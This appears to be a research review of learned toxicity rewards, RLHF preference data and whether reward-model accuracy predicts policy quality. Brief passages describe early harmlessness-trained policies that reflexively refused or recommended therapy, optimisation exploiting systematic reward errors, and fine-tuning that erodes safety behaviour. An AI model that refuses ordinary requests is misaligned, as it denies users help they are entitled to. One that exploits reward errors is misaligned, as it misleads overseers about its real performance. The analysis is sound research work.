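The reward missed half of the toxic comments, yet it trained a policy as clean as the classifier's. Whether a comment counts as missed depends on a threshold, which PPO does not use. Joselowitz and colleagues found that most of this reward's mistakes were close to the threshold. A toxic comment just on the wrong side of it counts as an error, but it can still score lower than a harmless continuation, and PPO will then favour the harmless one.

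The paper also lists the rewards for some comments before and after editing. The table shows how three of the edits changed each reward.

| Edit | Classifier | Reward from 70M model | Reward from 410M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase a harmless notice about deleting an article | +0.07 | −7.67 | −10.53 |
| Remove "you prick" from the end of a complaint | +2.85 | +0.02 | +6.47 |
| Add swearing and insults to a comment about history | −7.11 | −14.10 | −25.60 |

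The scales differ, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Both learned rewards correctly penalized a heavily abusive rewrite. But paraphrasing the deletion notice cut its learned reward by more than half, though it made no difference to the classifier's score. The smaller model's reward depended much more on the wording of a polite notice than on an insult at the end of a complaint.

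Paraphrasing had less effect on another harmless comment, where two paraphrases changed each learned reward by less than 2 points. Still, these examples suggest that the learned rewards respond to some features of style that don't affect the classifier's score, so training a policy on them could change its style as well as its toxicity. The share recovered measures only toxicity, so a value near 1 doesn't rule this out.

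The larger model's reward has an accuracy of 85% or more, which is hard to explain if the researchers simply paired outputs from before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the classifier had lowered that model's toxicity by only 1.5 points, so very few of those pairs would have contrasted toxic text with harmless text.

Toxicity labels may have helped to choose the training texts. The training procedure draws equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500, and the labelled training comments also number 1,500, with 750 of each kind. If these are the same texts, or if labels were used to choose which outputs went into the pairs, some of the reward's information about toxicity came from the labels. That would weaken the claim that inverse reinforcement learning recovered the reward from the model's behaviour, though it would not make the reward worse for training a policy.

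### A reward that increased toxicity

Fine-tuning the 70-million-parameter model on the reward from the failed set of runs raised its toxicity from 12.38% to 16.51%. The share of the successful classifier run's toxicity reduction that it recovered was therefore negative, at −0.73. This reward flagged none of the toxic test sentences, so its accuracy was 50%.

The increase would make sense if this reward scored toxic text slightly higher than harmless text, and the edited comments offer some support for that. The complaint's reward was 423.79 with "you prick" at the end and 422.67 without it. Adding abuse to a harmless comment about Croatia raised its reward from 426.91 to 427.43.

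PPO responds only to the difference between scores, so these differences of about a point are a training signal in the wrong direction, even though they are small next to scores above 400. The evidence is thin, since two other edits in the same table have identical pairs of scores but point in opposite directions, which may be a copying error.

Before fine-tuning on a learned reward, researchers can score a few dozen pairs of texts that differ only in an added insult and check that the insult lowers the reward. Accuracy at a threshold cannot replace this check, because a reward that labels every text harmless has 50% accuracy whether it ranks toxic texts above or below harmless ones.

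### Failure-aware rewards

The failure-aware experiment trained SmolLM2-360M separately on three rewards. The toxicity rate ended at about 9% with a standard IRL reward, 6% with a failure-aware reward and 4% with the ground-truth classifier. Failure-aware training closed three-fifths of the gap in toxicity rate between the standard learned reward and the ground truth.

The share recovered also depends on the starting rate, which is not given in the text, so the next table shows the share for several possible values. Bou and colleagues found starting rates of about 12% to 26% in related models, though they used their own set of prompts.

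| Assumed starting toxicity | Share, standard reward | Share, failure-aware reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 26% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 40% | 0.86 | 0.94 |

When the starting toxicity rate is high, even the standard reward seems to recover most of the reduction, although it leaves more than twice as much toxic text as the classifier does. Anyone who reports the share of the reduction recovered should therefore also report the remaining toxicity.

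The text does not name the judge either. The most likely candidate is the classifier that supplied the ground-truth reward. That classifier is an open model from the research group s-nlp, built on RoBERTa, an older language model often used for classification. If it was the judge, the policy trained on it was graded by its own reward, which gave that policy an advantage, and the 4% is probably too low. With a separate judge, the gap between that policy and the other two might be smaller.

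The accuracy results come from a different model. The researchers evaluated six learned rewards on preference pairs from Pythia-410M.

| Loss | How the method identified failures | F1 | AUROC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | standard IRL | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | standard IRL | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Margin | with the classifier | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy | with the classifier | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
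| Margin | from the reward's own scores | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy | from the reward's own scores | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The last reward, which has the best F1, has a larger STARC distance than the standard version with the same loss, contrary to the paper's text. The text also reports a reduction in distance of up to 24% relative to the standard methods, but the largest such reduction in the table is 11%, from 0.709 to 0.628, for a version that used the classifier. The drop from 0.822 to 0.628 is 24%, but both values are for failure-aware rewards.

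The table also contradicts the claim that failure-aware rewards vary less between random seeds. The spread in STARC distance was 0.002 to 0.003 for the standard rewards and 0.007 to 0.037 for the failure-aware ones. The spreads in F1 were about the same for both. The paper presents lower variation as a sign that its method reduces non-identifiability, so these results weaken that argument.

It is unclear which of the four failure-aware rewards trained the policy with 6% toxicity, and what the experiment shows about accuracy depends on which one it was. If it was the one with an F1 of 0.802, a reward further from the ground truth by STARC distance produced the less toxic policy. If it was the maximum-entropy version that used the classifier, F1 did not predict the improvement, because that version's F1 was no higher than the standard reward's.

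Of the three measures, only AUROC fits the toxicity results in every case. All four failure-aware rewards had a higher AUROC than both standard rewards, although one exceeded the better standard reward by only 0.004. One plausible reason for the fit is that neither AUROC nor PPO uses a threshold. But a single comparison between two learned rewards is not enough to recommend one measure over another.

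The researchers compared the standard maximum-entropy reward with the failure-aware version that uses its own scores on the 10,000 Jigsaw comments. The failure-aware reward was right on 82.5% of comments and the standard reward on 77.0%. Only the failure-aware reward was right on 1,001 comments, and only the standard reward was right on 457. The improvement varied by type of toxicity. The failure-aware reward got 407 more obscene comments right than the standard reward did, 248 more insults, 23 more identity attacks, and 7 more threats.

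These gains in accuracy affect a model trained with the reward only if it writes the kind of text on which the reward improved. Most of the gains were on obscenity and insults, so they could greatly help a model that often swears but would do little for one whose toxic outputs were mostly threats.

Because the policies come from SmolLM2-360M, the experiment does not show that a 5.4-point gain in accuracy produces a 3-point drop in toxicity. A comparison of failure-aware rewards learned from four models partly addresses this problem. The reward from the 360-million-parameter model was the most accurate, and the one from the 410-million-parameter model was slightly less accurate, so the method evidently works on SmolLM2 too. However, the comparison includes no standard rewards, and it is a poor test of how model size affects accuracy because the models come from three different families.

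The experiment still supports the weaker conclusion that the choice of reward can clearly change the toxicity rate of the same starting model. The reward from the method that was more accurate elsewhere led to lower toxicity, but it is hard to tell how reliable the gap between 6% and 9% is without the number of outputs or repeated training runs.

### Ranking pairs with a probe

A learned reward can also be useful without PPO. Wehner and Fritz used one to choose training pairs for DPO. They had Gemma-3-1B write five responses to each of 10,000 toxic reader comments from Civil Comments, then used a scorer to label the least toxic response as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. In the standard version, the scorer was a RoBERTa toxicity classifier. In the other versions, it was either one probe on the model's internal states or the average of ten probes.

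The researchers trained each probe on 500 of the model's responses, which the RoBERTa classifier had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Each probe therefore learns to imitate the classifier, but from labels on individual responses rather than from preference pairs. Its input is the model's internal state at one layer, averaged over the response.

The toxicity rate fell from 0.23 to 0.11 with the classifier, 0.14 with one probe and 0.15 with ten. One probe therefore achieved 75% of the classifier's reduction, and ten achieved 67%. Wehner and Fritz describe the probes' policies as 27% to 36% more toxic than the classifier's, but with 100 test prompts, that is a difference of three or four toxic responses, and ten probes did worse than one by a single response.

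The share of the classifier's toxicity reduction that the probe recovers is even less certain than the toxicity rates behind it, because it divides one noisy difference by another. The estimated share is 0.75, but if the test responses are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.4. The result is therefore compatible with the probe achieving no reduction or twice the classifier's. The interval reflects only the limited number of test prompts, not variation between training runs, because the experiment trained each policy once.

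Scoring the final outputs with the RoBERTa classifier probably made the probes look slightly worse than they were. The same classifier also supplied the probes' labels and ranked the pairs used to train one of the policies, so that policy is the most likely to have learned the classifier's mistakes.

DPO also requires relatively little of a scorer here, because the scorer only has to find the best and worst of five responses. Many of the pairs carry little information whichever scorer is used. If 23% of responses are toxic and the five are independent, all five will be harmless for about 27% of comments. The true proportion is probably higher, since some comments provoke toxic responses much more often than others. When all five are harmless, the classifier and a probe can disagree completely about which are best and worst without much effect on toxicity.

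Probes take little compute once the classifier has labelled the examples, so an accurate estimate of the share would be useful. With about 540 test prompts per policy, researchers would detect the difference between 11% and 15% about half the time at the usual significance cutoff, but they would also need more training runs.

Detecting the smaller difference between 11% and 14% four times out of five would take about 1,900 prompts per policy.

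### Accuracy and toxicity in the same policy

We can learn little about accuracy by comparing shares across these experiments, because the models, prompts, judges and training methods all differ. A fairer comparison keeps the policy and its training fixed and changes only the reward. The Pythia experiments allow this comparison, with accuracies measured on the 500 held-out comments.

| Policy | Reward | Accuracy against human labels | Toxicity after training |
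|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Classifier | about 83% | 6.71% |
| Pythia-70M | Learned reward | 74.6% | 6.15% |
| Pythia-70M | Failed reward | 50% | 16.51% |
| Pythia-410M | Classifier | about 83% | 22.16% |
| Pythia-410M | Learned reward | 84.6% | 22.29% |

The failed reward shows that accuracy matters when it is very low, since a reward that cannot detect toxicity will not remove it and may add to it. Among the more accurate rewards, higher accuracy did not go with less toxic output. In the smaller model, the learned reward was almost 9 points less accurate than the classifier but reduced toxicity at least as much. In the larger model, the two rewards had almost the same accuracy and effect.

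The SmolLM2 results suggest that differences between reasonably good rewards can still matter, since the model produced about a third less toxic text when trained with the better learned reward than with the standard one. The two experiments may have differed because rewards can produce different policies only if training changes the policy enough. The larger Pythia model hardly changed, so a mediocre reward would have looked as good as the ground truth. This does not explain the smaller Pythia model, which changed a great deal. Its learned reward may have ranked the model's own outputs better than its accuracy on Jigsaw comments suggests.

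For models of this size, a learned reward can often achieve most of the toxicity reduction that the ground-truth reward does, and Bou and colleagues report comparable reductions with their Bayesian rewards. The evidence that more accurate learned rewards reduce toxicity more is much weaker. It rests mainly on one failed reward and one comparison that uses accuracy figures from another model.

Joselowitz and colleagues already have most of what a better test would need, because they saved a reward from each of 60 training passes on the smaller model, and these rewards differ in accuracy. Researchers could choose five, from poor to good, and fine-tune the same very small model (70 million parameters) on each with identical settings. With a variation of about 1 point between seeds, they would need about 16 runs per reward to detect a 1-point difference in toxicity between two rewards four times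 out of five. The whole test would take 80 runs of 600 updates each.

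## Does a reward learned from general human preferences also lower toxicity?

Companies that build assistants usually train their reward models on raters' overall preferences between answers, not on toxicity labels. Toxicity affects such a reward only as far as it affected the raters' choices.

### What the raters judge

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected one of the best-known datasets of human preferences, often called HH. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which the reward model then learned to score lower. Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful, which included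 toxic language but also helping someone plan a bank robbery.

The full collection had about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. The two goals often conflict, because the most helpful answer to a harmful request is usually also the most harmful. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other.

The comparisons used to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, favoured helpfulness even more. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) prioritised helpfulness during training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who wanted stories, ideas and answers to questions. On prompts like these, outputs that insulted a protected group or contained violent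 or sexual content were too rare to show significant differences between models, so the reward model had few examples of toxicity to learn from.

### How much toxicity counts in the pairs

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) used Perspective to score the toxicity of answers in a large part of the HH data. They found that 5.7% of the preferred answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones scored above 0.5, so the raters leaned only slightly against toxicity.

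These two percentages limit what a reward can learn. At most 14.3% of the pairs can contain one toxic and one non-toxic answer. If toxicity in one answer were independent of toxicity in the other, about 13% of pairs would be of this kind, and raters would have preferred the toxic answer in 5 of every 13 of them. A Bradley-Terry reward with toxicity as its only feature would then subtract 0.44 points for a toxic answer. An answer that raters would otherwise choose 65% of the time has an advantage of 0.62 points, so it would still score higher if it were toxic. Toxic answers probably cluster on certain prompts, which would leave fewer of these mixed pairs but a clearer preference for the non-toxic answer within them.

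Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether such a reward detects toxicity. If a reward that guessed on every contrasting pair instead always chose the non-toxic answer, its accuracy over the whole dataset would rise by only about 1.5 percentage points (half the difference between 8.6% and 5.7%), however the toxic answers are distributed among the pairs.

### Toxicity before and after preference training

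Li and colleagues tested the effect on three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and on Llama-7B. They used about 100,000 HH comparisons and trained each model in two stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict the preferred answers token by token.
2. Either PPO or DPO, both starting from the SFT model. For PPO they used a public reward model with 6 billion parameters, which ranked 69% of held-out pairs correctly.

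The researchers tested the models on 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that easily produce toxic continuations and 1,200 non-toxic ones. A general instruction before each prompt either asked the model to respect human morals or encouraged it to be rude. They generated five continuations per prompt and used Perspective to measure expected maximum toxicity.

Toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell again after PPO or DPO, ending close to where it started. The net change varied between models and was mostly within the error bars. The pattern was the same for both sets of prompts and both instructions.

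The preference training had little effect on toxicity, but it did change other behaviour. The models failed to recognise 56.8% of morally wrong actions before training, compared with 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. They also revealed private information more often, mainly because of the PPO and DPO stage. Weak training alone therefore probably doesn't explain the small effect on toxicity, although PPO's learning rate for the two largest models was only 0.00000002, a two-hundredth of the rate for the smallest. By contrast, training does seem to have been too weak for the larger Pythia model in the experiments of Joselowitz and colleagues.

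Li and colleagues attribute the result to toxic text in the preferred answers, which SFT teaches the model to imitate. PPO and DPO then learn from the contrast with the rejected answers, which are usually more toxic, and this roughly offsets the toxicity SFT added.

The second half of this explanation fits the data better than the first. The preferred answers had an average toxicity of 0.13. On toxic prompts, the untuned 6.9-billion-parameter model averaged 0.413 in an earlier version of the study, so copying the preferred answers should have made it less toxic. Perhaps SFT made the models better at following instructions, and the test prompts were instructions to continue an offensive sentence.

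That earlier version, by Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), also reached a different conclusion about PPO. The table gives the expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts when the model was instructed to respect human morals.

| Pythia model | Untuned | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.302 | 0.270 | 0.075 | 0.207 |
| 410M | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.479 | 0.319 |
| 2.8B | 0.480 | 0.495 | 0.618 | 0.396 |
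| 6.9B | 0.506 | 0.541 | 0.597 | 0.497 |

Here PPO made the two largest models clearly more toxic, while DPO made them slightly to moderately less toxic. The 2025 version does not repeat this finding. It is more reliable because it gives error bars from five runs, but since the two versions disagree, even the direction of PPO's effect is uncertain.

PPO's large improvement on the smallest model is probably misleading. After reading its outputs, Li and colleagues suspected that the small models had overfitted and were closely imitating the preference data. Some of the best evidence for toxicity-specific rewards comes from a model of the same size, so that model's outputs are worth reading too.

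### Asking InstructGPT to be respectful

The InstructGPT experiments had already produced a similar result in 2022, on a much larger model. Ouyang and colleagues gave their models 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts in three ways: alone, after an instruction to be polite and respectful, and after an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. These are the average Perspective scores for the 175-billion-parameter versions.

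| Model | No instruction | Respectful | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| After SFT only | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT (SFT, then PPO) | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. It was 16% less toxic by this measure when told to be respectful and 40% more toxic when told to be offensive. Human ratings on 1,729 of the prompts also showed an improvement only with the respectful instruction.

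Instructing the models to be offensive instead of respectful raised GPT-3's toxicity score by 0.05 and InstructGPT's by 0.20. Preference training had made InstructGPT follow instructions, which is largely what the raters had rewarded. The raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

Without an instruction, the SFT model was less toxic than InstructGPT, so the gain from SFT disappeared during PPO. Li and colleagues found the opposite order in 2025. However, human raters also liked the SFT model's continuations least and thought they followed least well from the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the SFT model may have written very short or broken text, which would have little room for toxicity.

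### When harmlessness is part of the preference

General preferences seem to help more when raters are asked to judge harm. Bai and colleagues trained models with up to 52 billion parameters on comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers found these models much less harmful than models trained for helpfulness alone, which were far easier to provoke. The reward models also gave lower scores to harmful replies in a separate set of chatbot conversations, so some of what they had learned about harm applied beyond their training data.

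The early policies learned largely to avoid the subject, and many recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The crowdworkers had always picked the *worse* answer to a harmful request, so the pairs taught the reward model what to avoid but little about what a thoughtful reply looks like, and a plain refusal was enough for a high score.

Refusing reduces toxicity in a conversation where someone asks for abusive text. It helps less on RealToxicityPrompts, where the model gets half a sentence and may have nothing to refuse. This could be one reason why Anthropic's crowdworkers saw a large improvement while Li and colleagues, using data from the same collection, saw almost none. Anthropic's largest model was also more than seven times the size of theirs.

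Preference labels can also come from an AI model. *HRLAIF* (2024) used AI feedback on helpfulness and harmlessness, and tested the trained models on about 6,500 toxic prompts about minority groups. A classifier built for this test labelled 1.84% of the starting model's responses toxic. The rate was 0.76% with the basic AI-feedback method and 0.61% with the paper's own method, both measured at the same point in training.

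The number of toxic responses fell from about 120 to 49 with the basic method and to 40 with the new one. The fall from the starting model is much too large to be sampling error, so this is a clear case of broad preferences reducing measured toxicity. The gap between the two methods is only about one standard error, which is weak evidence that the new method is better.

### Base and instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models

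Released models appear to show a larger and more consistent benefit. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) compared the base versions of four models with the versions that Meta and Google had tuned to follow instructions. They used 2,400 prompts: a random sample of 1,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 severely toxic prompts, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion. The models always generated the most likely next token, and the researchers classified the outputs using a hate-speech classifier with a threshold of 0.5.

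| Model | Base | Developer's tuned version | After more tuning on harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not available | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not available | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Toxicity fell in all four models that had a base version for comparison. Most of the reduction was on the severely toxic prompts. On the random sample, Llama-2's rate rose from 2.2% to 2.8%, though with 1,000 prompts this could easily be chance.

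The comparison cannot isolate the effect of a reward because the developers changed many things between the two versions. They used their own demonstrations and preference data, and they were trying to reduce toxicity. Li and colleagues note that Llama 2's developers used proprietary data with additional safety labels. A tuned model might also reply to an unfinished sentence instead of continuing it. Isolating the reward's effect would require at least a comparison with the model just before preference training, and ideally also with a second policy trained in the same way on a reward learned without the safety data.

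### Toxicity after later fine-tuning on harmless data

The last column of the table shows that the reductions were fragile. Hawkins and colleagues trained the developers' tuned models for one pass over Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by training only a small number of added parameters. Toxicity increased in five of the six models, and Gemma-2B became more toxic than its base version. Llama-2's rate fell by 0.5 points according to the table and 0.1 according to the text, but either change is too small to matter.

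Hawkins and colleagues offer two possible explanations. If the models were losing the effects of their safety training, each model's toxicity should move back towards that of its base version. If they were learning behaviour from the new data, they should all end up with similar toxicity rates.

The results fit the second explanation somewhat better. The six rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before the extra training and from 5.8% to 8.8% after it. Among the four models with a known base rate, Gemma-2B started lowest and ended highest, while Llama-2 started highest and ended lowest. But each model had only one training run, and a longer run might give different results.

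Models that other developers had fine-tuned and shared online were just as hard to predict. An "uncensored" Llama-2 had a rate of 10.0%, but a Gemma-2-2B altered so that it would not refuse requests stayed at 0.8%, so removing refusals does not always bring toxicity back. One Phi-3 variant rose from 3.5% to 10.0%. Its name refers to ORPO, a method that trains on preference pairs, so preference training may have made it more toxic.

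Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing safety-related questions from both. They repeated each run with five random seeds. The models complied with many more unsafe requests after fine-tuning, but the increase varied with the seed. After four passes through Dolly, Llama complied with 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another.

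The researchers also measured how toxic the models' answers were when they complied with requests for hate speech. After training on Dolly, Mistral's answers became more toxic on average, and the worst ones became worse. Llama's average changed little. Because this measure leaves out refusals, a model can still produce more toxic text overall if it complies more often.

It is doubtful whether this experiment shows safety training wearing off. The paper calls both starting models instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the base versions, which Meta and Mistral released without instruction tuning. If the experiment used those versions, the models may simply have learned from Dolly and Alpaca to answer requests, including unsafe ones. That would also explain why Llama became much less compliant when Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with Llama's own.

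Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and it complied with fewer unsafe requests afterwards. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after fine-tuning. The results for small open models (at most 8 billion parameters) may therefore be weak evidence about models that a company fine-tunes on its own servers.

### A poor reward and a reward for something else

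A reward can fail to lower toxicity because it poorly predicts what it is meant to predict, as happened with the failed reward in Joselowitz et al. More informative pairs or a better method of fitting could fix such a reward, and its accuracy on toxicity labels would then rise.

InstructGPT's reward model had a different problem. It predicted labellers' preferences reasonably well, but they mostly preferred answers that did as the user asked. It predicted the choices of the labellers it had learned from 72% of the time, about as often as two labellers agreed with each other (73%), and those of new labellers 70% of the time.

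Making such a reward more accurate would not necessarily lower toxicity. A perfect model of the HH raters would still score the toxic answer higher wherever they preferred it. Lowering toxicity would require different comparison data, or a separate toxicity reward added to the general one.

Researchers can tell the two problems apart by testing a reward on two sets of answer pairs. The first set is held out from the reward's own preference data, and the second contains pairs that are identical except for an insult added to one answer. A reward that does badly on the first set is a poor model of its raters. If it does well on the first set but badly on the second, it has learned preferences that give toxicity little weight.

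Some rewards will pass both tests and still train a toxic policy, because they penalise an insult less than they reward a useful answer. Detecting them requires a third set of pairs, in which the more useful answer is also the more toxic one. The developer has to decide which answer raters should prefer in these pairs, since accuracy can't determine that, and then make sure that the raters' instructions reflect the decision.

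## Do more accurate reward models train better language models in general?

Toxicity experiments rarely vary a reward's accuracy while keeping everything else fixed, but researchers have done this for factual correctness, writing quality and general helpfulness. In these experiments, very inaccurate rewards produced bad models, but among reasonably accurate rewards, the most accurate one often did not produce the best model.

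### Moderately accurate rewards in question answering

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of T5, an older Google model with less than a billion parameters, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They rewarded relevance, factuality and completeness separately. For each quality, they trained a Longformer, a model designed for long documents, as the reward model and saved copies at different points in training, so the copies had the same architecture and data but different accuracies. They then ran PPO with these reward models and scored the answers with three separate ones.

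| Quality | Training steps of the rewards | Accuracy of the rewards | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

For all three qualities and all three model sizes, the paper reports that the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward. The size of the effect is hard to judge because the results appear only in plots, and the paper does not state the gap between the best policy and the one trained on the most accurate reward. For the smallest T5, the relevance scores run from roughly 0.45 to 0.70 and the factuality scores from roughly 0.78 to 0.98, but these ranges include policies trained on rewards that had barely learned anything, so they do not show that gap.

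The paper lists only one random seed, so luck could explain much of the pattern. If ten rewards all trained equally good policies on average, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only one time in ten. Repeating the runs with different seeds could show whether the most accurate rewards really train worse policies.

The judges are also less than a percentage point more accurate than the best training reward, so small differences between policies are hard to trust. The paper lists a single mean and standard deviation for rescaling the scores. If all the rewards shared these values, those with more widely spread scores had a stronger effect on the policy relative to the same KL penalty, regardless of their accuracy.

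Chen and colleagues suggest that moderately accurate reward models suit the task better and prevent overfitting. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the best-performing one gave more variable scores for relevance and completeness but less variable scores for factuality, so their measurements do not support a single mechanism.

Like the toxicity experiments, this experiment used PPO to train a small policy, with a classifier as the reward. However, its most accurate relevance reward was right only 69% of the time, while the less accurate of the two successful Pythia rewards labelled about 75% of comments correctly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether raising a toxicity reward's accuracy from 80% to 90% would help.

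### A newer test with creative writing

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. They trained Qwen3 models to write stories. The rewards came from generative reward models, which are language models that read two texts and write which is better. The ground truth was a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. The policies learned by online DPO, in which the reward model ranks new pairs of stories from the current policy throughout training.

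One experiment used seven checkpoints of a 4-billion-parameter reward model, with accuracies from 59.7% to 82.3%. The checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the one with 82.3%.

Another experiment compared reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict with ones that answered immediately. The reasoning models were more accurate at every size, but the ones that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Their average advantage at the policies' peaks was 126 points on the Elo rating scale. With the usual Elo scaling, the higher-rated policy's story would win about 67% of the time when judged by the ground truth. In five of the eight comparisons, the advantage was larger than the uncertainty in the ratings.

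Improving a poor reward model still helped. With immediate answers, the policy trained with the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter reward model peaked at 961 points, compared with 476 when that reward model was not fine-tuned. Larger reward models also usually produced better policies.

The ground-truth model answers immediately, so it may share preferences with the reward models that also do so. When Raychev and colleagues checked some of the stories with a different Qwen3 model, it preferred the policy trained on immediate answers in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of that policy's stories at its peak began with the same line, so a high rating did not guarantee varied writing.

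Writing quality is a much broader target than toxicity, and it gives a policy more ways to raise its reward without improving. The result suggests that toxicity training could have the same problem, but it does not show how large the problem would be.

### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N uses a reward without changing the language model. The model writes N outputs for a prompt, the reward scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

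In the first example about the new neighbour, the model wrote the harmless continuation about bees 50% of the time. With N = 4, at least one of the four continuations is about bees 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). Both the classifier and the learned reward rank the bee continuation highest, so both reduce the toxicity rate from 50% to about 6%. Fine-tuning left a toxicity rate of 3% with the classifier and 23% with the learned reward.

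The two rewards do equally well here because best-of-N, unlike fine-tuning, ignores the spacing and scale of the scores.

Best-of-N is also easier because all its candidates come from the unmodified model, so the reward only has to score the kind of text that this model already writes. The KL divergence from the original model is about ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 for N = 16. PPO can move much further from the original model, and Chen and colleagues interrupted training only if the divergence exceeded 20. But each best-of-N answer takes as much computation as N ordinary ones.

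### Ten rewards with different amounts of label noise

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well accuracy predicts the result of both methods. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model then served as the ground truth for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations.

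For each combination, they calculated the share recovered, as in the toxicity experiments but with an average reward instead of a toxicity rate.

The correlation between pairwise accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N (N = 1,280) and 0.64 for PPO. Accuracy therefore accounted for about 57% of the variation with best-of-N and 41% with PPO, so rewards with similar accuracy could train policies of quite different quality.

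If a reward's mistakes were purely random, accuracy would predict much more. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Wen and colleagues worked out numerically how much of a policy's gain in learned reward would then be a gain in true reward. Their equations simplify to

real share of the gain = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

At 60% accuracy, about 10% of the gain would be real, compared with half at 75% and about 90% at 90%. The measured values did not all follow this curve, even with best-of-N, so the rewards' mistakes were not just noise of this kind. Some were presumably systematic, and optimisation can exploit those.

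Wen and colleagues then changed the test set to see what would make accuracy a better predictor. The table gives rank correlations, which measure how closely the ranking of the rewards by accuracy matches their ranking by results.

| Test set and measure | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, written by various models | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pairs written by the starting policy | 0.64 | 0.65 |
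| Two responses per prompt, pairwise accuracy | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Five responses per prompt, accuracy over all pairs | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Five responses per prompt, best measure of rank agreement | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Using more responses per prompt helped a little. With a fixed number of human comparisons, the benefit remained for best-of-N but mostly disappeared for PPO. Testing on the policy's own text did not consistently help.

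The quality of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. For PPO, accuracy was most informative on pairs of a very good and a middling response, while for best-of-N, pairs of a middling and a poor response were more informative. PPO pushes the policy towards highly rated text, so the reward has to distinguish between good outputs. If the same holds for toxicity, a pair with a mild insult and a harmless sentence is a better test for PPO than a pair with a slur and a compliment.

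Accuracy also became a steadily worse predictor of PPO results as the researchers replaced more of the test prompts with reworded or merely similar ones.

The result closest to toxicity comes from the safety prompts, which are mostly about when to refuse a request. On these prompts, the rank correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the language model's performance was 0.69 for best-of-N and 0.53 for PPO.

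These correlations are less precise than they look, since the 90 combinations come from only ten reward models. The main PPO experiment gives a rank correlation of 0.61 without a KL penalty, but an appendix gives 0.48 for what should be the same set-up. In the appendix, the correlation rose to 0.67 with a moderate penalty, then fell slightly with a stronger one. Reversing labels at random is also an artificial way to make a reward worse. When Wen and colleagues instead trained rewards on different amounts of data, accuracy predicted the results less well than when the rewards differed in their underlying model.

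### Reward models from a different lineage

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder accuracy test, with 1,865 prompts on subjects including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

The benchmark predicted best-of-N results very well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of the responses it chose was 0.87. The seven tasks covered subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but not toxicity.

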